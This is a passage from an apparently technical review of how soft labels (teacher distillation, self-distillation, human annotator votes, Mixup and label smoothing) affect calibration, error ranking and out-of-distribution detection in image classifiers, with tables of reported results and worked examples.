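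Zhang and Sabuncu compared the two procedures using a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The student's ECE was almost identical to the teacher's when both networks' logits were divided by the temperature, and generally much lower when only the teacher's were. However, at one of the two hard-label weights they tried, ECE became fairly large at temperatures above 3, probably because the labels were no longer confident enough. Accuracy was still excellent at $T=4$, so a search guided by accuracy could again have chosen a badly calibrated network.

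In distillation, the student tends to learn whatever level of confidence the labels contain, so replacing hard labels with a teacher's probabilities doesn't by itself improve calibration.

### Confidence without the teacher's accuracy

A small student that copies a large teacher's confidence is usually less accurate than the teacher, so it can be more overconfident. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) measured this on CIFAR-100 in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*. They used ordinary distillation, dividing both networks' logits by 4, and then repeated it with the teacher's logits divided by an extra 1.5. The table gives their results for two teacher–student pairs. The average confidences are calculated from the reported accuracies and the overconfident and underconfident parts of ECE.

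| Teacher → student | Extra softening | Teacher accuracy | Teacher confidence | Student accuracy | Student confidence | Student ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | No | 79.4% | 88.7% | 72.7% | 89.6% | 16.9% |
| ResNet32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | Yes | 79.4% | 78.8% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 8.7% |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | No | 75.6% | 86.8% | 75.3% | 86.5% | 11.1% |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | Yes | 75.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 78.0% | 3.6% |

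Without extra softening, each student's average confidence was within a point of its teacher's. The ShuffleNet was nearly seven points less accurate than its teacher, which accounts for most of its higher ECE. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) states that the distillation objective transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. In these two pairs, confidence transferred more reliably than accuracy.

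Kim, Park and colleagues, whose main claim is about accuracy, distilled 17 teachers into each of two small students. The teacher's calibration error predicted the student's accuracy better than the teacher's accuracy did ($R^2$ of 0.92 and 0.90, against 0.68 and 0.56). They explain this by treating an overconfident prediction as a mixture of a calibrated prediction and the hard label, so the more overconfident the teacher is, the closer distillation comes to ordinary hard-label training. Softening the teacher's predictions further raised student accuracy in 10 of the 11 teacher-student pairs they tested with ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100.

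However, these experiments don't separate the effect of a teacher's good calibration from that of its softness. They measured calibration error averaged over all classes, including the wrong ones. Extra softening raised this error from 0.081 to 0.131 for the ResNet32x4 teacher, yet its student became both more accurate and better calibrated. Slightly underconfident teachers also worked well, and the researchers suggest that such teachers balance the excessive certainty of the hard labels. A teacher's softness may therefore matter more than its calibration.

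Language models can pass on overconfidence in the same way. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher that answered 44.7% of a set of algebra questions correctly with an average confidence of 74.5%. A student trained on the teacher's output probabilities had 26.6% accuracy and 48% confidence. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the teacher's internal activations as input. The probe was well calibrated, and a student trained on the probe's predictions instead had 29.4% accuracy and 35.5% confidence.

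Keeping only the teacher's top answer turns the soft label back into a hard one, so it doesn't solve the problem. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), language models trained on the teacher's full distribution matched its confidence when they were confident themselves. Those trained only on its top answer were mostly overconfident relative to the teacher.

### Distillation on blended images

Distillation can also use Mixup's blended images. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four large image networks as teachers, without Mixup. They then trained a small MobileNet to match each teacher's predictions on blends of two images, with $T=2$ for both networks. In the CIFAR experiments, the student used no hard labels. The table compares this method with ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100, and each pair gives the result for unblended images first.

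| Teacher | Teacher ECE | Student accuracy | Student confidence | Student ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.5% | 82.8% → 86.3% | 86.4% → 87.5% | 4.0% → 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.7% | 82.8% → 85.8% | 87.4% → 88.8% | 4.8% → 3.2% |
| ResNet152V2 | 6.2% | 82.0% → 84.1% | 88.0% → 88.9% | 6.1% → 5.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 2.9% | 79.6% → 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.5% | 3.1% → 3.6% |

Ordinary Mixup improves calibration by lowering confidence, but in this experiment confidence rose by about a point with every teacher. ECE fell for the students of the first three teachers because their accuracy rose more than their confidence, which reduced their overconfidence. The student of ConvNeXt-Tiny was underconfident, like its teacher, so the same change increased its ECE. Medina and colleagues state that blending lowered ECE in every case, but it rose for ConvNeXt-Tiny in their figures.

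The paper's claim that the method cuts overconfidence tenfold compared with a student trained without a teacher is also unreliable. That student's reported results on CIFAR-10 are an accuracy of 96.4%, an average confidence of 98.6% and an ECE of 10.7%. Overconfidence can add at most 3.6 points to the ECE, and underconfidence must add less than overconfidence does because average confidence is above accuracy, so the ECE can't be more than about 7%.

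The teachers had trained only on ordinary images, not blends. For a nearly even blend, a teacher's prediction was often far from the corresponding mixture of its predictions for the two originals. The students' predictions were closer to that mixture than their teachers' were, so the students didn't simply copy the teachers' behaviour on blends.

On ImageNet, the students of the three stronger teachers had an ECE of about 4%. The weakest teacher's student had an ECE of 19.4%, higher than the teacher's own 15.2%, even though the student was more accurate (69.5% against 65.9%).

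### Inheriting OOD detection

Lee and Cheon tested whether a student can learn to detect OOD inputs from a teacher's labels alone. They applied outlier exposure to the teacher, a wide residual network, using Tiny-ImageNet images as outliers. The teacher then labelled the in-distribution training images, and a student with the same architecture trained only on those images.

Outlier exposure had made the teacher less accurate and worse calibrated on familiar images. Distillation reversed most or all of this damage:

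| Training data | Measure | Original network | Teacher after outlier exposure | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Accuracy | 97.02% | 96.82% | 97.17% |
| SVHN | ECE | 2.38% | 2.65% | 2.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 95.12% | 94.74% | 95.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 3.85% | 4.07% | 3.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 76.63% | 75.58% | 76.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | ECE | 12.06% | 14.79% | 10.61% |

The student also kept the teacher's ability to detect OOD inputs, and so did a student with a different architecture, a DenseNet with half as many parameters. The next table gives the AUROC of networks trained on one of the CIFAR datasets.

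| OOD inputs | Teacher | Student, same architecture | Student, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84.3% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 95.2% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| House numbers | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

This is the best evidence that a soft label can improve OOD detection without any OOD images in the student's training data. The necessary information must be in the probabilities the labels give to classes on familiar images. Label smoothing lowered AUROC in the same study, so the effect of a soft label depends on how it distributes probability among the wrong classes. Lee and Cheon don't explain which feature of the teacher's labels improved detection.

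Lee and Cheon's approach still needs outlier data, because the teacher used such data. The choice of outliers also mattered. Exposing teachers to handwritten digits, Tiny-ImageNet or both improved detection on different OOD datasets, and the students showed the same pattern as their teachers each time. The near-perfect AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet is weak evidence of generalisation, since the teacher's outliers came from that dataset. Lee and Cheon acknowledge that nobody knows how to make such labels without a teacher that is already good at OOD detection.

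Only the teacher's developer needs outliers. Someone else could use the teacher's labels to train a smaller network that is more accurate and better calibrated than the teacher and detects out-of-distribution inputs about as well. A teacher trained without outliers doesn't offer this benefit. In Lee and Cheon's tests, students of ordinary teachers had about the same AUROC as those teachers.

### Rankings of the wrong classes

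Few recent studies seem to have tested self-distillation for OOD detection. The most relevant is *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which builds on RankOOD. RankOOD trains a network on hard labels and uses its predictions to find a typical ranking of all the classes for each true class. It then trains a new network to reproduce these rankings. The idea is that an OOD image may get a high score for dog without the high scores for wolf and coyote that images of dogs usually get.

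For a ranking in which $\pi(i)$ is the class in place $i$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{z_{\pi(i)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{z_{\pi(j)}}}$$

Each term compares one class with those ranked below it. For the cat photograph with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the ranking cat, dog, fox, truck, the terms are 0.185, 0.408, 0.313 and 0. The first is the ordinary hard-label loss. The second and third are smaller when the network places dog above fox and fox above truck. If the three wrong classes had equal probabilities, these two terms would add up to 1.79 instead of 0.72. This loss therefore penalises equal probabilities for the wrong classes, which label smoothing encourages.

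RankOOD uses one ranking per class, so it ignores differences between images of the same class and often lowers accuracy. Denipitiyage and colleagues combine RankOOD's ranking loss with self-distillation, using the first network's probabilities for each image. On CIFAR-10, the combination roughly halved FPR95 compared with hard-label training, for both near and far OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes, it also gave a lower FPR95 than RankOOD with every logit-based score they tried, and raised accuracy by up to 5.3 points.

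The gain came from the combined loss, so it isn't evidence that ordinary self-distillation halves FPR95. The combined loss also did better than the other distillation methods in the comparison, which suggests that the ranking terms add a benefit beyond matching the teacher's probabilities.

### Teachers trained with soft labels

A teacher trained with label smoothing can be accurate and well calibrated but still produce poor labels. Zhang and Sabuncu cite Müller and colleagues, who found that smoothing a teacher's labels made distillation less effective. Smoothing probably has this effect because it removes information about how individual images resemble other classes.

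In the extreme case, a teacher fits its smoothed labels perfectly. With four classes and $\alpha=0.1$, it gives every cat the probabilities 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025, so distillation at $T=1$ is the same as label smoothing. A higher temperature softens the label, to 0.67, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11 at $T=2$, but every cat still gets the same label, with equal probabilities for dog and truck. In Lee and Cheon's experiment, students inherited their teachers' AUROC, so a teacher trained with label smoothing might also pass on weaker OOD detection, but Lee and Cheon didn't test this.

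Studies disagree about whether training a teacher with Mixup helps its students. Kim, Park and colleagues found that teachers trained with Mixup produced students that were 0.4 to 1.7 points more accurate for all nine architectures they tried. Mixup also made all of those teachers more accurate, so the students' improvement may not come from softer labels. Medina and colleagues cite an earlier study by Choi and colleagues, which found that Mixup weakened distillation by making the teacher's features and logits too smooth.

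### Repeated mistakes

A teacher's labels can also be wrong. If the teacher mistakes a fox for a cat with 0.83 confidence, training on its label alone trains the student to make the same mistake. Mixing in the hard label can counteract this, but only in proportion to the hard label's weight.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the uncertain teacher*, correct such labels before the student trains on them. Let $p_{\text{top}}$ be the teacher's probability for its wrong top class and $p_{\text{true}}$ its probability for the correct one. They move the smaller of these two amounts from the former to the latter:

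$$0.5\,p_{\text{top}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.7\,(p_{\text{top}}-p_{\text{true}})$$

If the teacher gives the fox photograph 0.83 for cat and 0.04 for fox, the amounts are 0.415 and 0.553. Moving 0.415 from cat to fox leaves cat with 0.415 and raises fox to 0.455, so the correct class is narrowly ahead. The probabilities for dog and truck don't change. The method also fine-tunes the teacher to be less certain about examples it finds hard. On five text classification tasks, a small student averaged 92.5% accuracy with the whole method, compared with 88.2% with ordinary distillation.

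Self-distillation can remove labelling errors, and it can also pass a network's mistakes on to the next generation. If someone has mislabelled a cat as a truck, a network that has learned from many correctly labelled cats may still predict cat, which is a better label than the original. But if the network consistently mistakes a certain kind of fox for a cat, its predictions will replace correct labels with wrong ones.

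Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, analysed this balance for a linear classifier trained on two Gaussian clouds of data with randomly flipped labels. The analysis uses a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it. Self-distillation helped mainly by removing label noise. Without noise, it lowered the error rate by less than 0.4 points. Too many generations of distillation made the classifier worse, but stopping early avoided this. Experiments on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained ResNet supported several of the predictions.

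When Zhang and Sabuncu ran ten generations on CIFAR-100, accuracy generally rose and test cross-entropy improved, so more generations aren't always harmful. However, a single generation with a higher teacher temperature raised accuracy more than all ten at $T=1$. Using the running average's predictions directly as labels also gave lower accuracy and higher ECE than Beta smoothing, which uses those predictions only to rank images by confidence. A network's ranking of images by confidence may therefore be more useful for making labels than its exact probabilities.

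In the Gaussian model, hard labels made from the classifier's own predictions reduced errors nearly as much as soft ones, but Takanami and colleagues measured only error rates. The choice between hard and soft labels probably matters more for calibration, because a hard label trains the network towards full confidence even when the label is only the network's own prediction.

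## Experiments with labels that record human uncertainty

Label smoothing and Mixup soften labels by formula, and labels from a teacher model can repeat the model's mistakes. When several people judge the same photograph, their answers measure how ambiguous it is to human viewers. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators systematically disagree, the distribution of their answers estimates the true class probabilities far better than any single answer.

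Dataset builders usually keep only the majority answer from the people who label an image. If 60% of them label a blurry photograph as a cat and 40% as a dog, the majority label gives cat a probability of 1. A network that fits this label perfectly also gives cat a probability of 1, even though only 60% of the people chose it.

### Counting votes or asking for probabilities

The simplest way to make a human soft label is to count votes. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset CIFAR-10H, for which 2,571 people sorted the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes, giving about 51 votes per image.

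Votes don't record how unsure each person was. If everyone is 51% sure that a picture shows a truck and 49% sure that it shows an automobile, everyone votes for truck and the result is a hard label. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked people for probabilities instead. Each person named the most likely class and its probability, added a second class if they wished, and marked the classes that were definitely wrong.

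In their example, someone gives truck 70% and automobile 20%, which leaves 10% to divide among the other classes they haven't ruled out. If they rule out the six animals, airplane and ship get 5% each. A second person gives automobile 60% and truck 40%, and rules out everything else.

| | Truck | Automobile | Airplane | Ship | Six animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
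| Second person | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label (average) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Label from their votes alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, has labels from about six people for each of 1,000 images. A person typically took 32 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H vote. Six people therefore spend 192 seconds on an image, while 51 CIFAR-10H voters spend about 92. Because asking for probabilities takes more total time but fewer people, it makes most sense when annotators are hard to find, as with medical images.

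### Training on CIFAR-10H

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of convolutional network on 9,000 of these images at a time, using either human votes or hard labels as targets. They tested the networks on other CIFAR-10 images and on photographs from ImageNet, including a set of unusual members of the ten classes, such as zebras for "horse" and gazelles for "deer". The table gives averages over the eight networks, with cross-entropy measured against the true class.

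| Test images | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, human labels | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Unusual ImageNet examples | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The benefit was larger on images that differed more from the training set. Some of the benefit probably came from lower confidence alone. The hard-label networks' cross-entropy of 2.9 is worse than the 2.30 of uniform guessing, so temperature scaling with a high enough temperature would also have lowered it.

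Human labels made the networks much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. That should make it easier to withhold doubtful predictions, which label smoothing usually makes harder. But Peterson and colleagues compared only average confidences, which don't show how reliably the networks gave mistakes lower confidence than correct predictions.

In a further experiment, they took networks already trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and fine-tuned them with several kinds of label. One kind gave every image of a class the average of that class's votes. These are the cross-entropies for a DenseNet:

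| Fine-tuning labels | Held-out images, against human votes | Held-out images, against the true class | Newly collected images, against the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Mixup | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Average votes for the class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Votes for the image | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| One vote drawn at random in each pass | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Training on the human votes for each image worked better than training on votes averaged over each class, so the differences between images carried useful information. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, human labels had a large advantage only when the model's predictions were compared with human votes. Hard labels and Mixup did slightly better when predictions were compared with the true class.

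In the last row of the table, every label the network sees is hard. If eight of ten people vote cat and two vote fox, the network trains on "cat" in about 80% of passes and "fox" in the rest. The average loss is still the same as with the soft label, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. A majority label is overconfident because it always discards the minority's votes.

### Calibration error on CIFAR-10H

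In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) measured ECE on CIFAR-10H. They trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch on 8,000 of the images and tested it on the other 2,000, with ten runs per method. The last column is the rank correlation between the entropy of the network's predictions and the entropy of the human votes, which is higher when the network is unsure about the same images as people.

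| Training labels | Accuracy | ECE | Correlation with human uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 7.0% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 6.0% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 9.8% | 0.25 |
| Human votes | 86.9% | 1.9% | 0.39 |

Training on human votes gave by far the lowest ECE, though Mixup was more accurate. The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which might remove much of the difference in ECE. It probably wouldn't remove the difference in the correlation in the last column, because temperature usually changes the ranking of inputs only a little. Label smoothing reduced this correlation, as one would expect if smoothing erases differences between images of the same class.

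The networks also had little training data, since only CIFAR-10's test images have human votes. Hard-label networks trained on the full training set of 50,000 images are usually better calibrated, so training on human votes would have less overconfidence to correct.

Soft labels made from only a few votes can still help. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated five votes per image, training on the resulting soft labels gave a cross-entropy of 0.59 against the full set of votes, compared with 0.73 for majority labels and 0.51 for all the votes. Drawing one of the five votes in each training pass lowered it to 0.56. But soft labels did worse with 50 simulated votes than with 25, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) used real labels from three to five people on subjective text tasks and found only slight improvements in ECE.

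CIFAR-10S is another reason for caution. Collins and colleagues trained three kinds of network on about 7,000 images but varied the labels of only 900, most of them images on which people disagreed. They measured calibration error with a root-mean-square version of ECE.

| Labels for the 900 images | Calibration error | Cross-entropy against human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 27.7% | 2.03 |
| Uniform over the ten classes | 20.3% | 1.60 |
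| CIFAR-10H votes | 20.1% | 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10S probabilities | 20.3% | 1.37 |

Uniform labels contain no information about what each image shows, yet they reduced calibration error as much as human labels did. The content of the human labels affected only cross-entropy. Knowing which images are ambiguous may be enough to improve calibration, but the experiment didn't test whether softening any 900 labels would have worked as well.

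### Human and synthetic labels for ambiguous digits

Collecting votes can also correct wrong labels, so a network trained on the resulting soft labels may improve because the labels are more accurate rather than because they are soft. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects by also training on hard labels made from the new majority votes.

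They used about 3,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 2,500 from Ambiguous-MNIST, in which a generative network blends two digits and a classifier supplies a synthetic soft label. Both samples deliberately included many hard images. The researchers recruited 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, with about six people per image. (An appendix gives 160 people, but 480 fits the number of annotations.)

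An "unsure" answer counts half as much as a "yes", so someone who answers "yes" to 1 and "unsure" to 7 produces the label 0.67 for 1 and 0.33 for 7. The final label is the average of these labels across people. Counting "unsure" as much as "yes" gave similar results.

People disagreed on 40% of the MNIST images and 81% of the ambiguous images. Their majority answer differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images. For the ambiguous images, it differed from the synthetic label's top class about 33% of the time.

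Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks six times each. They used two measures in place of ECE: KL divergence from the human labels, and the Brier score, which is based on squared differences between predicted and human probabilities. Lower is better for both. The table gives the results for LeNet, a convolutional network, with accuracy measured against the new majority answer.

| Test images | Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence | Brier score |
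|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, people agreed | Original hard | 93.9% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| | New majority | 93.5% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| | Human soft | 95.2% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, people disagreed | Original hard | 73.9% | 2.21 | 0.29 |
| | New majority | 73.7% | 1.66 | 0.28 |
| | Human soft | 76.6% | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Ambiguous, people agreed | Synthetic soft | 77.7% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| | New majority | 92.5% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
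| | Human soft | 96.5% | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Ambiguous, people disagreed | Synthetic soft | 56.3% | 1.61 | 0.33 |
| | New majority | 60.7% | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| | Human soft | 65.1% | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Where people agreed about an ambiguous digit, most of the accuracy gain over synthetic labels came from correcting the top class. Soft labels cut the KL divergence by about half or more compared with majority labels on digits that people disagreed about. Because the two kinds of label have the same top class, this is good evidence that softness itself brings predictions closer to human judgements.

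The synthetic labels were also soft but gave worse results than hard majority labels, so a soft label can do harm if it spreads probability over the wrong classes. The comparison favours human labels because people also supplied the test labels. Measured against the synthetic labels, the network trained on them was 88.0% accurate on the disputed digits, while the one trained on human soft labels was 59.4% accurate. However, human perception seems the more sensible standard for the blended digits, because nobody wrote them with a particular number in mind.

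Networks trained on human soft labels were also less confident about images that people were unsure about. For the two-layer network on ambiguous digits, the correlation between its confidence and the share of unsure annotators was −0.72 with human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with synthetic labels. These correlations were measured on training images, whose labels already reflected the annotators' uncertainty, so they are mainly evidence that the network learned its labels.

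The study does not use temperature scaling, and its test sets have only 457 and 373 images. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against extending the results to natural photographs, medical images or text. They found similar training behaviour on CIFAR-10S with four other networks, but describe this result as preliminary.

### How people see Mixup's blends

In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), Collins, Bhatt and colleagues asked 159 people about blends of CIFAR-10 images. In one task, 70 participants chose the blend that looked like an even mixture of two classes. Their average choice was close to 50/50, but many individuals chose a different ratio.

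In another task, 81 participants saw a blend, learned which two classes it contained, and estimated the proportions. Typical estimates followed an S-shaped curve instead of Mixup's straight line, as if people tended to see one class or the other. On average, participants judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. Their confidence averaged 63% for even blends and 79% for 90/10 blends. Another eight people could assign probability to any class, and some chose classes that weren't in the blend.

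Collins and colleagues then added 2,070 blends to 7,000 ordinary training images and varied only the blends' labels. They averaged the results over two kinds of network and again used root-mean-square calibration error:

| Labels for the blends | Calibration error | Cross-entropy against human votes |
|---|---|---|
| No blends | 28% | 2.02 |
| Uniform | 25% | 2.16 |
| Mixup's proportions | 23% | 1.65 |
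| People's estimated proportions | 24% | 1.78 |
| Estimated proportions, softened where people were unsure | 19% | 1.48 |

Mixup can therefore improve calibration even though its labels don't match what people see. Replacing the proportions in its labels with human estimates brought no improvement, and uniform labels achieved more than half of Mixup's reduction in calibration error. These results fit the view that Mixup helps largely by lowering confidence.

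Adding people's stated doubt helped, but it also made the labels softer overall. Without a control that softened Mixup's labels by the same average amount, we can't tell whether it mattered which blends people were unsure about. The researchers also fitted curves to the human estimates, leaving out the participants' uncertainty, and applied them to ordinary Mixup training. Calibration error was 10% with or without the curves.

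### One true label or a spread of answers

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that calibration against the majority answer is the wrong test when people inherently disagree. Take 100 blurry photographs that 60% of people call a cat and 40% call a dog. "Cat" counts as correct every time under the majority standard, which gives these errors:

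| Network's confidence in cat | ECE against the majority label | Gap from the share of people voting cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 40% |

The two standards rank the networks in opposite order. Baan and colleagues propose measures that compare each prediction with the frequency, ranking and entropy of the human answers.

The right standard depends on what the label means. If the label says whether a message is polite, people's disagreement may be part of the answer. When the label names the object in a photograph, votes only show how hard the object is to recognise, and a 60% vote for cat doesn't mean that such photographs show cats 60% of the time. A network could therefore match the votes perfectly and still be miscalibrated about what the photographs show. CIFAR-10H partly avoids this problem because people disagree little on about 70% of its images, which helps explain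 how training on votes could also give a low ECE.

### Detecting unfamiliar classes

There seems to be no published test of whether human soft labels detect unfamiliar classes better than hard majority labels. The ImageNet photographs that Peterson and colleagues used all belonged to known classes, so they tested generalisation. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did measure AUROC on unfamiliar classes, but only to compare two ways of using the same human votes:

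| OOD inputs | Score | Soft labels | One vote drawn in each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Maximum softmax probability | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | Energy | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| SVHN | Nearest neighbour | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax probability | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearest neighbour | 80.1% | 80.3% |

The differences are small, and on SVHN they are within the variation between runs. The table doesn't show whether recording human uncertainty helps or hurts, because it doesn't include a network trained on majority-vote labels for comparison. An improvement is plausible, since human votes preserve information about which classes resemble each other, and label smoothing removes it.

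### Cost and larger datasets

Peterson and colleagues paid participants $1.50 each, about $3,900 in total, for votes on 10,000 images. At the same rate, votes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would cost about $19,000. About 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement, so collecting extra votes only for those would be cheaper. But with hundreds of classes, people could hardly consider every class for each image.

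Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, collected soft labels on a larger scale, from at least 11 people per object for about 149,000 objects in three benchmarks of ordinary and street photographs. They showed annotators a suggested class to make the task manageable. On some datasets, people tended to accept the suggestion when unsure, which made the labels too confident. A statistical correction removed at most about half of this bias.

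## Released models and shared benchmarks

Most people who use an image classifier download one that somebody else trained, often without knowing whether its training labels were hard or soft. If label smoothing and Mixup harm OOD detection as much as the ImageNet experiments suggest, the harm should appear both in these released networks and in public benchmarks. However, one public benchmark ranked the family of methods that includes Mixup as the best available.

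### Two generations of torchvision weights

Torchvision, a popular library of trained networks, offers both older and newer weights for many architectures. The older weights come from a simple training recipe with hard labels, and the newer ones come from a longer recipe that includes label smoothing and Mixup. Xiong and colleagues compared the two for ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The newer weights raised accuracy from 76.18% to 80.92%, but the AUROC of the maximum logit score fell from 83.02% to 72.84%, and FPR95 rose from 53% to 85%. The AUROC of the k-nearest-neighbour score, which uses the features, changed little, from 80.64% to 79.91%.

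Two more elaborate scores did even worse. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the logits, fell from an AUROC of 84.0% to 53.5%, close to guessing. NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training examples, fell from 86.7% to 65.8%. The k-nearest-neighbour score went from the worst of these four with the older weights to the best with the newer ones, so someone who chose a score using the older weights would need to choose again after upgrading.

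This comparison can't isolate a cause because the newer recipe adds label smoothing, Mixup and five other changes at once. Any one of them could be responsible, or two that are harmless separately could do harm together.

The case against soft labels therefore depends instead on the single-change runs on 200 ImageNet classes, and on the finding that retraining only the last layer with hard labels restores the lost AUROC of the maximum logit score. However, the combined recipe lost only 4.2 points in the 200-class runs, compared with 10.2 points here. Those runs used a smaller network and a shorter training schedule. Longer training on soft labels might explain the rest of the loss here, but nobody seems to have tested this on the full dataset.

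### A survey of 523 classifiers

In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance...* (2023), Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv evaluated 523 released ImageNet classifiers from the torchvision and timm libraries. Using maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, they measured calibration and how well the score ranked correct predictions above mistakes. All the test images came from classes the models were trained on.

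AUROC for this ranking ranged from 77% to 88% and had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03). For example, EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small vision transformer. But EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy on the predictions kept at any coverage, because too many of its most confident predictions were wrong. ViT-B/32-SAM reached 95% at every coverage below 50%.

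Galil and colleagues studied training methods by comparing pairs of networks that shared an architecture and a recipe except for the method being tested. Distillation improved both AUROC and ECE more than adversarial training, pretraining on a larger dataset or semi-supervised learning did. It often helped even when the teacher was much worse than the student on both measures, so the gains can't simply come from copying a teacher's good ranking. But distillation tended to improve only one of the two measures when the teacher was an unpruned version of the student.

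Among transformers in the XCiT family trained without distillation, larger networks tended to rank their predictions worse (a correlation of −0.79 between size and AUROC), while among those trained with distillation, larger networks tended to rank them slightly better (0.35).

These results are encouraging for teacher-made labels, but the survey counted distillation in any form, which could include students trained on only the teacher's top class, a hard label. The survey also can't separate the effect of the labels' softness from the teacher's other effects, such as correcting wrong labels.

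Temperature scaling usually improved the ranking as well as calibration. The networks whose ranking improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while the ranking tended to get worse in those with a temperature above 1. This may explain why Zhu and colleagues saw temperature scaling slightly worsen the ranking on CIFAR, where hard-label networks are usually overconfident and need a temperature above 1.

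A temperature below 1 could help smoothed networks in particular. Suppose a network makes two predictions among 1,000 classes, each with a confidence of 0.75. In the first, the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, and in the second, nearly all of it goes to a single rival. Halving the temperature raises the first confidence to 0.9999 but the second only to about 0.90. The second prediction has the larger maximum logit, which is a sign of a mistake in smoothed networks, so the lower temperature correctly ranks it below the first. This is only a possible explanation, because the survey didn't group networks by the labels they were trained on.

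### Does label smoothing explain the weak rankings?

Xia and colleagues propose that label smoothing is one reason some accurate networks in the survey are so bad at rejecting their own mistakes. Developers usually choose training recipes for accuracy, and smoothing is so common on ImageNet that papers often don't mention it. Xia and colleagues give the EfficientNet papers as an example. They found that many of the weak networks had been trained with smoothing, and their own experiments, which changed only the smoothing strength, showed that it can cause this weakness.

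The proposal is plausible, but smoothing doesn't explain which released networks do well. In an appendix, Galil and colleagues list seven recipes for vision transformers, three of which produced excellent rankings:

- All three successful recipes used label smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$.
- Three of the four less successful recipes also used it, at about the same strength.
- The only recipe without smoothing was one of the less successful ones.

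The successful networks trained with smoothing might have done even better with hard labels. One of their recipes used the same optimiser as Xia and colleagues' transformer, and smoothing made that transformer's ranking worse.

Galil and colleagues conclude that batch size is the only remaining possible explanation, since the successful recipes all used larger batches, but CutMix is another candidate. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area, so it also produces soft labels. All four less successful recipes used it, and none of the successful ones did. Galil and colleagues consider advanced augmentation an unlikely explanation because two of the successful recipes did without it. That shows augmentation is unnecessary, but it could still do harm. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, also perfectly separates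 the successful recipes from the less successful ones, so seven recipes are too few to identify the cause.

### Released models and unseen classes

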